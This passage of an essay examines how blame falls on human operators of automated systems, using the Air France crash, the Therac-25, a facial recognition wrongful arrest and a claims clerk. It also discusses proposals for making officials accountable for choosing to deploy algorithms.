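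The aircraft's design made the mistake harder to correct. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the nose was very high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned, so the right action set off an alarm. The two junior pilots also had less practice at flying manually, the problem Bainbridge described, because they had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbus aircraft, where they monitored more than they flew.

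French investigators listed training and the feedback from the aircraft's systems among the causes, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus had known that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish also blames the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot counts as having failed.

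Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have seen the fault, and inquiries had traced it to the manufacturer before the public heard about it. Elish expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents, when people look for a cause before anyone has investigated.

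Green describes a similar case involving AI. Detroit police arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system misidentified him. The companies behind the technology blamed the officers, and the police chief, who had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The detective should have looked for other evidence, but the chief chose to give detectives a tool that was nearly always wrong.

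Shielding operators from all blame would also be a mistake, since the flight simulator studies suggest that people who feel responsible make fewer errors. How much blame a person deserves depends on what they could have done. If the clerk had 20 minutes for each claim and never opened a file, much of the fault would be hers. If she had only two minutes, most of it would belong to whoever set the quota.

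### Whose decision it is

A decision without friction can still be a person's own. An experienced doctor may agree with a correct diagnosis at once, and the decision is still hers if she would have rejected a wrong one. The clerk's approval is not her own decision if she would have signed the opposite recommendation just as readily. Her office could check this by giving her closed claims with some of the recommendations reversed. Bainbridge warned against adding artificial failures to a working system because operators would stop trusting it, but using closed claims in a training exercise avoids most of that risk.

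A person can also be responsible for a decision by making it in advance. The regulators who told pilots to obey their collision-avoidance systems took responsibility for what would happen when pilots did. If the clerk cannot realistically object, then the officials who chose the software, accepted its error rate and set her workload decided the claims she handled, and should answer for the results.

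Green proposes that before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency should have to justify it in writing, with evidence that it works and that staff can oversee it. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not go ahead without approval. This would put senior officials on record as making the most important choice, which is whether to use the algorithm at all. It would also help after an accident such as the Minab strike, where the last person to approve may have had less influence than those who maintained the target records.

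The main difficulty is that responsibility can disappear when many people share it. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who called this "the problem of many hands" and used the Therac-25 as an example. Programmers, managers and executives had each contributed to its failures, so it was hard to hold any one of them accountable. A written justification helps only if a particular official signs it and faces consequences if it proves false. An agency that wants the software may also test it leniently, so someone outside the agency needs access to the results.

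Sometimes it is more honest to remove the human signature. Green accepts that an algorithm may do most of the deciding where it has passed rigorous tests and the rules leave little room for discretion. If 200 of the clerk's 240 daily claims were of this kind, the office could openly let the software settle them and give claimants a way to have a person reconsider. The clerk would then have 12 minutes instead of two for each of the other 40.
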